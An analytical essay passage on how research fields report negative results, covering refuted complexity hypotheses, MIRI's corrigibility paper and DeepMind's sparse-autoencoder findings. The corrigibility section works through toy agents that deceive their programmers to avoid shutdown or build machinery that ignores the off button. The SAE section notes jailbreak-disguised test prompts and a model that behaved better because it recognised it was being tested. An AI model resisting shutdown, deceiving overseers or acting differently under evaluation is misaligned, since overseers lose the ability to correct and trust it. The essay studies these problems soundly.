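Other hypotheses were refuted within a few weeks of ETH. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the hypothesis was that no algorithm could solve it in *n*^*c* steps for any fixed *c* below 2. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, gave an algorithm that takes *n*^1.9992 steps. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refuted a hypothesis about finding tightly connected groups of points. Because every paper had named the hypothesis it used, Fischer could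 also list more than a dozen kinds of problem whose warnings had "lost their basis".

The warnings did not all end up in the same position:

| Warning | Assumption named | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No exact *L*^1.9 algorithm for edit distance | SETH | Original support gone, no faster algorithm known; Zhou derives the warning from another hypothesis |
| No algorithm for colouring an *n*-point graph with three colours whose exponent grows more slowly than *n* | ETH | A slightly weaker version survives under an older hypothesis |
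| No much faster algorithm for Klee's measure problem, which asks how much space a set of overlapping boxes covers | Hyperclique | Open again |
| No algorithm beating *n*² by a fixed power for problems equivalent to 3SUM | 3SUM | False, since the new algorithm speeds up all of them |

The last row differs from the others because its problems are equivalent to 3SUM, so a faster algorithm for one gives a faster algorithm for all.

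The older hypothesis in the second row dates from 1990. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to it. The hypothesis rules out only algorithms whose exponent is a smaller power of the formula's length, such as the length to the power 0.99. The new algorithms are nowhere near that fast, so many warnings based on ETH survive with a tiny loss in the exponent. Brunner and colleagues contrast this with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of research "irrelevant". The headline exaggerated the loss, much as earlier reports had exaggerated the original warning. Some precise bounds do disappear, though, because the older hypothesis is too weak to rule out improvements as small as a logarithm in the exponent.

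The lower bound for edit distance also still has some support besides Zhou's. Brunner and colleagues note that nobody has refuted the corresponding hypothesis for formulas with clauses of any length. The four steps above work for those formulas too, so a much faster exact algorithm for edit distance would still imply a startling result about satisfiability.

### Reopening conditions

"Unless SETH is false" worked well as a reopening condition because it was precise enough for everyone to agree when somebody had met it, and because each theorem included it, so readers didn't have to find a separate document. The catalogue entry on 3-SAT lists ETH and SETH in a separate field, so it is easy to see when the entry needs revising. Some papers are now more careful still. *Precedence Constraint Scheduling on a Fixed Number of Machines* (2026), for example, states the assumption that each lower bound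 needs, instead of relying on ETH or SETH.

Researchers could also tell from the condition where to direct their efforts. Fischer argues that hypotheses should not be dogmas and that they "mark the current frontier of our algorithmic knowledge". Someone who wants a faster algorithm for a problem that depends on a hypothesis should first try to refute the hypothesis.

A direction that meets the condition is worth reconsidering, but not necessarily promising. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) concerns the shortest network that joins a set of points. It notes that many questions previously settled under ETH are open again, but that speeding up the best known method would still take "highly nontrivial techniques". Gasarch suggested replacing the 3SUM hypothesis with a new one that sets the limit at *n*^1.5, at least until AI finds a slightly faster algorithm.

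An experimenter can't usually state her assumptions so completely. The researcher whose detector only learned to flag long answers might write that the idea is worth retrying with training data in which true and false answers are equally long. That condition is useful, but the detector may also have failed for a reason she never noticed. And even if someone releases such a dataset, people may not connect it with her old post, whereas news of a refuted hypothesis reaches the whole field within days.

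### Barriers that name a class of methods

A different kind of warning rules out methods instead of goals. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a power of the input's length, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in a reasonable time. Whether the two classes are the same is a famous open question. In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every program access to an "oracle", a device that answers questions of some fixed kind in one step. They constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. Many proofs would work just as well if every program had the same oracle, and no such proof can settle P versus NP, because its conclusion would be false for one of the two oracles. The result leaves researchers free to work on the question and gives them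 a test to apply to a proposed proof before spending months on it. Some proofs avoid the barrier. Fortnow mentions one in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), for a theorem about how much a powerful but untrustworthy prover can convince a limited checker of.

Fischer's algorithm works by a method outside the classes that earlier barrier theorems had ruled out. The simplest version of his problem involves four tables of numbers and a sum of *n*⁴ products, each using one entry from every table. One theorem showed that an algorithm can't save anything if it only multiplies four combinations of entries, one from each table, and adds up the results. A second covered algorithms that may multiply the tables in stages, as long as they fix the order in advance. Both theorems are correct, but neither covers the new algorithm, which breaks the sum into many smaller pieces and chooses whichever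 of two orders takes fewer steps for each piece. It takes *n*^3.99999 steps, which is a tiny saving but enough to refute the hypothesis. Fischer obtained it in a long chat with ChatGPT, and his paper doesn't say whether the barriers helped to suggest the idea. Because the theorems described exactly which methods they excluded, he could at least explain why they didn't apply to the algorithm.

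## MIRI's paper on shutdown designs that failed

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Stuart Armstrong of the University of Oxford looked for a way to design an AI that lets people switch it off. They proved that the design they examined most closely did not meet their own requirements, yet they ended the paper by calling the field "ripe for study". Some researchers have since built on the paper, while others, including Soares and Yudkowsky, treat the failures as a sign that the problem is very hard.

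### Five requirements

Soares and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. They expected most advanced systems to resist correction by default, because a system can do little for its goal once it is switched off. In their model, an agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent scores outcomes with a utility function and always picks the action with the highest expected score.

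The programmers start with a function *N* for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and a function *S* that rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into one function *U* that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
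4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues *N*.

A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. Suppose the agent expects 10 points if it keeps running and 1 point if it shuts down, and there is a 50% chance that someone presses the shutdown button. It then expects 5.5 points overall. If deceiving its programmers would lower its score for running to 9 points but cut the chance of a press to 10%, it would expect 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 points, so it deceives them. Raising the shutdown reward to 20 points gives the agent a reason to get itself shut down. An honest agent now expects 15 points, but one that gives up a point of its score for running to raise the chance of a press to 90% expects 18.9. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might do harm on purpose to make people shut it down.

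### Utility indifference

Armstrong's technique, called utility indifference, adjusts the shutdown reward so that the agent doesn't care whether anyone presses the button. In the paper's version, the combined function is

*U* = *N* if nobody presses the button,

*U* = *S* + *f*(*a*) if somebody does.

Here *a* is the agent's first action, and *f*(*a*) is a correction:

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*].

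Each E is the average score the agent expects if it takes action *a* and the stated event follows. The correction therefore gives the agent the score it would expect from running, minus the score it expects from shutting down.

In the example with a shutdown reward of 1 point, the correction for an honest agent is 10 − 1 = 9, so it expects 10 points whether or not the button is pressed. If it deceives its programmers, it expects 9 points either way. The agent therefore does better by being honest, however much deception would reduce the chance of a press. It also still shuts down when told to, because its first action has already fixed the correction, which adds the same amount to every remaining option.

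This method meets the first requirement and removes the incentive for the kinds of manipulation in the example. But until somebody presses the button, the agent behaves exactly like one that pursues *N* and believes nobody will ever press it, and both of the method's failures follow from that.

### Disobedient machines and a coin toss

Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop on command takes a little extra work, which lowers the score on *N* by 1 point. If the machines keep running after a shutdown command, the score on *S* is −100.

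| Software | *N* without a press | *S* after a press | Correction | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The agent chooses software that ignores the button, because the correction cancels the penalty. It would make the same choice if the penalty were −1,000,000, or if choosing obedient software lost it only a hundredth of a point. The design therefore completely fails the fourth requirement, and the same reasoning applies when the agent rewrites its own code.

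The other failure involves a coin toss that earns the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5 points. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, then no press means heads, so E[*N* | no press] is 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm and expects 10 points, even though the coin is still fair. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that its programmers would press the button.

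Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem, and left the details to future work. For instance, the correction could give the agent the points it would have earned after the same toss if the button had stayed unpressed. After tails, that is 0 points, so the arm is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 points, no better than watching.

They considered the machinery problem harder because compensating the agent for a press is central to the method. They also noticed a tension between the fourth and fifth requirements. An agent that cares only about *N* before a press won't use any resources to keep its machines obedient, but one willing to use any amount might waste enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down. Armstrong's version of indifference avoids the machinery failure, but it still leads agents to take bad gambles, as if they held false beliefs.

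### Open problem, unsatisfactory method

The abstract ends by saying that no proposal has yet met all the requirements, "leaving this simple problem in corrigibility wide-open." The conclusion repeats "wide open" and adds "ripe for study", which clearly invites researchers to work on the problem. "Wide open" alone could have meant only that the problem was unsolved, and people might have good reason to avoid an unsolved problem.

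The verdicts on methods are less encouraging, though Soares and colleagues never use the words "dead end":

| What they assessed | Their verdict |
|---|---|
| The shutdown problem | Wide open |
| The formula for utility indifference | Not a satisfactory solution |
| Any simple combination of *N* and *S* in the same form | Possibly none can meet the requirements |
| Penalties for deception, or uncertainty about the goal | Unlikely to lead to a general understanding |
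| Utility maximisation as a framework | Researchers may have to abandon it, but it is unclear for what |

Only the verdict on the formula, a claim that something cannot work under stated assumptions, rests on a proof. The verdicts in the last three rows are informed guesses, and the wording reflects this difference.

A problem can remain open even when one approach to it is a dead end. A reader who confuses the problem with the approach may take "wide-open" as encouragement to work on utility indifference, or take that approach's failure as a reason to give up on shutdown. The abstract does little to prevent the first mistake, because it calls some proposals "interesting" and doesn't name the one that failed. Readers have to find that in the body of the paper.

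In one sentence, Soares and colleagues say that if a project or method can't produce corrigible agents, that is probably enough reason to abandon it. In context, this is advice for anyone trying to build a highly autonomous AI, not a reason to stop studying shutdown.

### What the authors wanted readers to do

MIRI's *New paper* (2014), the institute's announcement, introduced corrigibility as "a new problem area". MIRI also described the paper as the first in a series supporting its research agenda, and a separate proposal, MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems*, set out plans to study several ways of designing corrigible agents. Soares, in *A Guide to MIRI’s Research*, told newcomers that the fastest way to contribute was to read a research forum, note the open problems, "and solve one". (By 2019 the guide carried a note sending them elsewhere, since MIRI had only lightly updated it in four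 years.)

The most direct statement came a decade later in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recall trying to "rally external research around that flag" to see whether anyone could find "a deep fix instead of just a patch". People's memories of their motives can change in ten years, but this one matches what MIRI published at the time. None of these statements addresses whether readers should keep trying to repair utility indifference.

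They also regret some of the presentation. They now wish they had chosen a name like the "preference-learning problem", because their real subject was an AI that keeps accepting corrections to its goals. They report that many outsiders saw the simple puzzles and concluded that MIRI expected AI itself to be simple and mathematical. The 2015 paper had stated twice that the button was only a model.

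### Researchers who started from the failures

Koen Holtman, an independent researcher, treated the five requirements almost as a specification. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), he restated them, added a sixth, and constructed an agent that he proved would meet all six under stated conditions. Those conditions involve choices such as making the agent stop after any button press, even one caused by a falling rock, which he chose because he didn't trust software to tell rocks from people in an emergency.

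Few others tried to solve the shutdown problem. In the forum thread *Question*, Holtman told a reader that he had searched for earlier work in 2019, partly by looking for papers that cited the 2015 one. He found about 60 papers, but just a few were left after he removed those that merely mentioned corrigibility or described the problem without contributing to a solution. That doesn't show that the paper put people off, since nobody knows how many would have worked on shutdown without it. But citations alone would have been a very misleading measure of how many people had accepted the paper's invitation.

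Ryan Carey was one of the few. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), he tested another simple form of utility indifference, in which the reward for shutting down equals what the AI expects once it has reached the state where the button matters. The AI may still gain by avoiding that state, for instance by using the button's hardware for something else. Carey concluded that the reward should instead match what the AI would expect if it avoided shutdown.

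A later contest brought in more people. According to *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, one of its two topics was the shutdown problem as set out in the 2015 paper, and Soares was an adviser. The organisers knew of only "a handful of serious attempts" at the contest's problems and aimed it mainly at newcomers. Anyone proposing a solution had to explain how it dealt with the paper's main difficulties and how it might fail. Open Philanthropy supported the contest with $75,000. *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023) reports 118 entries across the two topics, though the prize money presumably helped attract them.

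Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for another negative result. He considered two conditions that sound reasonable for an agent that should be indifferent to shutdown:

- If one action scores higher than another both with and without a shutdown, the agent prefers it.
- If two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher average score.

Snyder proved that no agent can always satisfy both without going round in circles. These invented numbers show how:

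| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score with shutdown | Score without | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The first condition requires the agent to prefer A to B and C to D. The second requires it to prefer B to C and D to A, so its preferences form a circle. The design in the 2015 paper avoids the circle by violating the second condition. Its agent compares options only by what happens without a shutdown, so it picks A over D even though a shutdown is 90% likely either way.

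Soares, the 2015 paper's lead author, judged Snyder's entry and expected it to be useful for analysing proposals, because people can ask which condition each proposal gives up and why. He added that impossibility results "have a history of revealing paths forwards". These comments are the clearest evidence of how he thinks people should use a negative theorem.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley used his theorems in this way and won $16,000. He later published three theorems in *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), suggesting that agents that satisfy some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. In the contest entry, he went through such conditions one by one, looking for one that an agent could safely violate. He settled on completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of two options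 or be exactly indifferent between them.

People violate completeness too. Someone torn between careers in law and music will usually still be torn if the law firm offers an extra $100. Thornley wants agents to have this kind of gap between any two futures in which the button is pressed at different times, so that they won't give anything up to change when it is pressed. He proposed training them by repeatedly placing them in the same situation and rewarding balanced choices. He called this method speculative and worried that the gaps might disappear as an agent became more capable. Thornley (2025) continues this work as part of a wider project to design and train AI using decision theory.

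### Do the failures show that the problem is hard?

In the resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if there were a natural design for AI that lets people fix its mistakes, simple models would probably contain some trace of it. They say that every attempt to find one ran into trouble, and that real systems only add complications. MIRI also held workshops with mathematicians, including a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but none of them had a really good idea.

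Another part of the resources, reprinted in the forum post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, concludes that corrigibility "doesn't seem like a live possibility today". This is a warning to companies that hope to build a corrigible superintelligence soon. Yudkowsky and Soares still invite researchers to work on the problem. They write that the failed workshops do "not mean that the territory has been exhausted", because the world has put far less effort into corrigibility than into string theory.

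Critics commenting on the post said that the 2015 paper covers only agents that maximise expected utility, and that there is little reason to assume advanced AI will do so. One thought strong evidence would be more like 20 papers, each relaxing the assumptions in a different way and mapping how to escape the resulting theorems. A defender answered that expected utility is "the best theory we've got, and this theory says we're screwed". Another commenter objected that having no better theory doesn't make this one reliable.

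Holtman is more dismissive. In a comment on the contest announcement, he wrote that the paper had "launched the myth that corrigibility is super-hard", and called the technical problem mostly solved. When another reader asked why MIRI's impossibility results were wrong, he replied that MIRI had none, because the paper had proved only that one approach failed. That reader had apparently picked up a stronger claim than the paper made. But "mostly solved" is also too strong. The reader pointed out that a proof about a utility function in a toy model doesn't show how to train a real system to behave that way, and Holtman conceded that people can only speculate about that for now.

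The critics are right about what the 2015 theorems prove. Their objection has less force against the later theorems, because Thornley's conditions are weaker than expected utility maximisation and Snyder's result applies to any agent without circular preferences. The problem therefore looks difficult under several sets of assumptions. But each theorem also suggests a way around it, and Holtman's search suggests that very few people had looked for one by 2019. A few years of failure by a small group is only weak evidence that a problem is hard.

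Max Harms, another alignment researcher, would in effect drop the fifth requirement by making corrigibility the AI's only goal, with no separate *N* to compete with it. He hopes that a nearly corrigible agent would help people finish correcting it. In the comments on the post, he wrote that there were theoretical arguments for and against this, that people would have to test it, and that he wouldn't bet his career on it, "much less the world."

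The book's resources also gave one reader the urge to solve the puzzle. He had what seemed like a good idea within seconds, found no faults in it after a few minutes, and published a short post. A colleague suggested comparing it with Armstrong's old papers, and it turned out to be very close to utility indifference with a known fix for the coin problem. He took the post down because the idea wasn't new, though he still thought it solved the narrow puzzle of switching between two goals and wondered why the book treated that puzzle as open. The resources describe a flaw that fits utility indifference, which is that the AI acts as if nobody can ever press the button, but they refer to the method only as "[some other clever idea]". If they had named it, he could have looked it up before writing his post.

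## Google DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. Its title names the method that failed, which the abstract of MIRI's corrigibility paper didn't do. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a tool that many researchers hoped would make the inside of a language model readable. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that SAEs did worse than a much simpler method on a practical test, and that the team would put less work into SAEs. They carefully explained how far this conclusion went, but two months later a newsletter described DeepMind as backing away from the whole field.

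### Two ways to read a model's activations

A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates layer by layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers, and nobody can tell what they mean just by looking at them.

A linear probe tests an activation for one property. To train one, a researcher collects labelled examples, say harmful and harmless requests, and fits a weight to each number in the activation so that the weighted sum is high for the harmful ones. A perceptron does essentially the same calculation. Probes take little compute to train, but the researcher has to know what to look for and have examples of it.

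An SAE needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation **x** as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

**x** ≈ **b** + *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

Each **d** is a direction, meaning a fixed list of numbers as long as **x**, and **b** is a constant. The *z* values, called latents, give the strength of each direction in this particular activation. An SAE for Gemma 2 2B might have 73,728 latents, with only 80 to 320 of them above zero at a time. In its standard form, training minimises the average of

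‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + … + |*z*ₘ|),

where **x̂** is the reconstructed activation. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of latents, and λ sets the balance between them.

Researchers' hopes for SAEs came from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than there are numbers in its activations by giving each concept its own direction. An SAE might recover those directions, and people could then name each latent by looking at the text that activates it, such as question marks or legal terms. The most ambitious hope was a complete list of the concepts a model uses. Since nobody has such a list to check an SAE against, researchers mostly measured how accurately SAEs rebuilt activations and how few latents they needed.

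### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with ambitious tasks, they should already be useful for some task today. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and expected SAEs to have an advantage when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. A probe that weighs thousands of numbers can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, and a classifier that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to do so.

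The DeepMind team trained on 4,046 prompts, checked their choices on another 1,014, and ran the final test on 3,850 from different datasets. They disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. They also made some alarming prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that had not appeared in training.

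They measured the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Classifier | Prompts like the training data | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the whole activation | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Worse than the linear probe |
| Best single latent | Much worse | Worse, though sometimes close after fine-tuning |

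The team suspected that its SAEs did worse because they were trained on general text instead of the model's own chats. Fine-tuning them on chats closed only about half the gap. The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions. It scored less than 0.002 below a probe on the original activations on familiar prompts, but 0.048 below it on new ones, so the reconstructions had lost some useful information.

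The post's opening summary is more negative than its results section, which reports that five or more latents "largely" closed the gap with the linear probe. Reports of failed drug trials tended to err in the other direction, with abstracts more positive than their results.

SAEs did help the team in one way, by revealing problems in its datasets. By looking at the most useful latents, the researchers noticed that only their harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well just by spotting question marks. They fixed this and similar flaws before the comparison, and they acknowledge that the linear probe therefore benefited from the SAE too.

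### A parallel study with 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran a broader test at about the same time, reported in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page, and made them harder in four ways: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data from a different source. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best ordinary method, then picked again with SAE probes among the options. Adding SAE probes gave no consistent improvement under any of the four conditions.

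*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results kept disappearing. SAE probes at first beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes combined information from every word of a text, but the ordinary methods still used only the last word. When an ordinary method also used every word, the figure fell to 8.7%.

The agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both, and both relied mainly on SAEs that DeepMind had trained for Gemma models. Kantamneni and colleagues did repeat their core results on a Llama model, but they also limit their claim in the published abstract, writing that they "cannot discount SAEs' utility on other tasks."

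### What the post advised

Smith and colleagues' view of SAEs fits one of the four meanings of "dead end", that the method yields too little for the effort it takes. In their summary, they announce that the team is "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" and will keep SAEs as one tool among others. They don't claim that SAEs are useless or that nobody should work on them, but they doubt that SAEs will be a "game-changer" and speculate that the field is "over-invested" in them.

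This guards well against both kinds of misreading. The title limits the negative results to downstream tasks, practical uses that can be described without mentioning interpretability. The statement that SAEs are not useless is in the summary, where most readers will see it.

The claim about over-investment is harder to act on. Suppose 100 people work on SAEs and the right number is 40. Sixty should leave, but all 100 read the same claim, so if they reason alike, they will make the same choice. The post also doesn't estimate how much effort the field was spending or what that effort would achieve elsewhere, so it is appropriate that the post uses the word "speculate" for this claim.

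The post partly deals with this problem by distinguishing the SAE work it discourages from the work it encourages, so researchers can tell which kind their own project is. It advises against pursuing further small gains in the trade-off between accuracy and number of latents. It encourages cheaper ways of training SAEs, and projects that find the cause of a known flaw and check that a change fixes it. One such flaw is feature absorption, where a latent for a general concept fails to respond in some cases because a more specific latent has taken them over.

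The team also suggests alternatives for people who want to leave SAE research, including comparing versions of a model and studying models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive. It could imagine returning to SAEs if it found an important and tractable direction, or if there was significant progress on their core flaws. This condition for returning is much vaguer than "unless SETH is false", and reasonable people could disagree for years about whether anyone had met it.

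Much of the post is about how to build better SAEs. It recommends a recipe for training them on chat data and presents a new penalty for latents that respond too often, which the researchers hoped others would try. One of them explained in the comments that the team would probably have checked the idea further if it had been continuing with SAEs, but thought it better to release it than not. A newcomer who reads that far finds a method, some encouraging graphs and an unfinished experiment, and is in much the same position as the reader of the eleven-page post on the small-model detector. The post could have encouraged more SAE work, though people later complained that it deterred researchers too much.

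### Would a perfect SAE have passed?

Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the experiment tested the wrong claim. It tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is not specifically a claim about SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people can understand, a classifier limited to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe.

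An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose harmful intent is spread over 200 latents that vary independently, and each averages a third of a standard deviation higher for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Adding up *k* latents multiplies the difference by *k* but the random variation only by √*k*, so the two kinds of prompt end up √*k*/3 standard deviations apart. If the variation is normally distributed, the classifier ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one 59% of the time with one latent, 85% with 20, and 99.96% with all 200. The SAE in this example has found every concept correctly, but it loses because its classifier can use only 20 latents in the test.

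The real results don't fully fit this story, because 20 latents were nearly enough for familiar prompts and fell short mainly on new ones. But Smith and colleagues had similar doubts. They listed several possible causes of the failure, including that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, that their SAEs had missed the right concepts, and that the latents captured misleading clues just as well as real ones. The first would be a fundamental problem for this use of SAEs, while better training might fix the second. They wrote that, in hindsight, they were unsure whether even an optimal SAE should win.

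Marks counts a linear probe as ordinary machine learning, rather than interpretability, when people use it only to classify. If such a probe beats an SAE, he thinks the main lesson is that the task needed interpretability less than people had supposed. So he wanted the negative conclusion to extend beyond SAEs to interpretability more broadly, though he also saw little reason to have expected interpretability to help with this task. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the post, replied that he had become less hopeful about interpretability in general, but still thought SAEs were underperforming for the effort the field had put into them.

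Marks proposed a fairer test, in which a person uses their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. He and his colleagues had removed a classifier's dependence on gender this way, without any examples labelled by gender. But he conceded that this task was easier than he had thought, since deleting gendered words had also turned out to work well.

### One experiment and an overall verdict

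Nanda answered that the harmful-intent experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. He also cited several other practical tests that had gone badly, a growing list of known flaws in SAEs, and their few successes, which seemed niche or contrived. He found it "kinda awkward to simultaneously convey my aggregate update" and this one piece of research, which was more emotionally salient than his other reasons. Members of his team disagreed about how much the experiment should count.

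The post had made the same point. Its conclusions section calls the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and cites negative results from three other groups on probing, unlearning (making a model forget something) and steering (changing its behaviour by adjusting its activations). But the summary describes one experiment at length and compresses all of this into "this and parallel work", so someone who reads only the summary learns almost nothing about the rest of the case.

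Made-up odds show why the difference matters. Suppose a reader starts out undecided about whether SAEs will transform interpretability, and thinks each of the four negative results is 1.5 times as likely if they won't as if they will. If the results are independent, the odds against SAEs become 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. If Marks is completely right, the two probing results count for nothing and the odds fall to 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, which still favours doing less SAE work. A reader who believes the verdict rests on the harmful-intent experiment would instead return to even odds, and might well go back to working on SAEs. The post's conclusion would have held up better against this criticism if its summary had listed the main evidence and roughly how much each piece mattered to the decision.

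### Praise, a newsletter and an overcorrection

The moderator who added the post to LessWrong's curated list liked that it combined negative results with a deeper change of mind while "seeming pretty well-calibrated about the extent of the update".

Some of that calibration was lost outside the forum. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that trying to reverse-engineer AI systems neuron by neuron had produced almost nothing in over a decade. The newsletter version opens with the statement that DeepMind was deprioritising "its work on mechanistic interpretability". The AI Frontiers website version, which has the same date, refers to "work on sparse autoencoders, their leading approach to mechanistic interpretability". The website's wording is correct, because Smith and colleagues had called interpreting the concepts inside language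 models a crucial problem, and most of the directions they were moving to were also in interpretability.

Both versions describe the experiment itself correctly further down, then cite it as one of five disappointing techniques to argue that people should plan on mechanistic interpretability not working out. The authors preferred representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons and which Hendrycks had helped develop. DeepMind's result gives that preference some support, because a linear probe also reads a pattern across the whole activation. The result is much weaker evidence against the other ways of breaking a network into parts.

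At least one reader quoted the article in the forum thread *SAE vs. RepE* and asked whether "focus should no longer be put into SAEs". The first person to reply described some SAE work as less interesting, such as applying SAEs to yet another model without comparing them with anything, and other work as more interesting, such as fixing known flaws, and linked to DeepMind's post as a good critique. This is close to the advice Smith and colleagues had given, but it reached the reader only because somebody in the thread knew the original post.

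Over-deterrence also seems to have spread by word of mouth. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga reports meeting people who say SAEs don't work and imply that one should do something else. The blogger considers this an overcorrection and thinks DeepMind's post was the turning point. Even this sympathetic account describes DeepMind as "stopping work" on SAEs and taking up probes instead, a simpler and more drastic change than the team announced.

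### SAEs after the warning

In December 2025, the DeepMind team went further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks in favour of problems where it could measure practical progress. The newsletter's sentence, which had been wrong in May, was now closer to the truth. The team also restated its verdict on SAEs in a more usable form. It said that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that someone who already knows what to study does better to build a dataset for it.

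In one of the team's examples, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% on the company's alignment tests, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed this awareness by subtracting a direction from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

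Later work also supported the advice to stop trying to improve reconstruction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so they could check what SAEs found against the true features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, four leading SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. One of the three was the Matryoshka design, which Smith and colleagues had singled out as an optimistic sign because of its progress on feature absorption.

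Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real models while keeping some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. These SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones on how easily people could interpret the latents (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing a model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). But in the version that best matched normal SAEs, each direction could still move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. Two random directions in a space this large are nearly always about 90 degrees apart, so an SAE could still learn something within that limit. The researchers concluded only that the usual scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features, not that SAEs never find any.

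SAEs have had defenders too. One of the negative results behind DeepMind's verdict was AxBench, a steering benchmark subtitled "Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders." Another paper responded with the title *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, according to *Methodological disaster zone*, a rap about interpretability on a Stanford website. And in November 2026, in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) was replacing the parts of GPT-2, an old language model, with a variant of SAEs to trace how it produces a behaviour.

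A more fundamental challenge came from researchers who doubt that networks need untangling at all. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own neurons describe its computations as sparsely as SAEs do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition. It estimated that about 90% of neurons in one open model have one main function, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reported that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on added error to 23 models. Larger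 models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, which leaves more for a person to read. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

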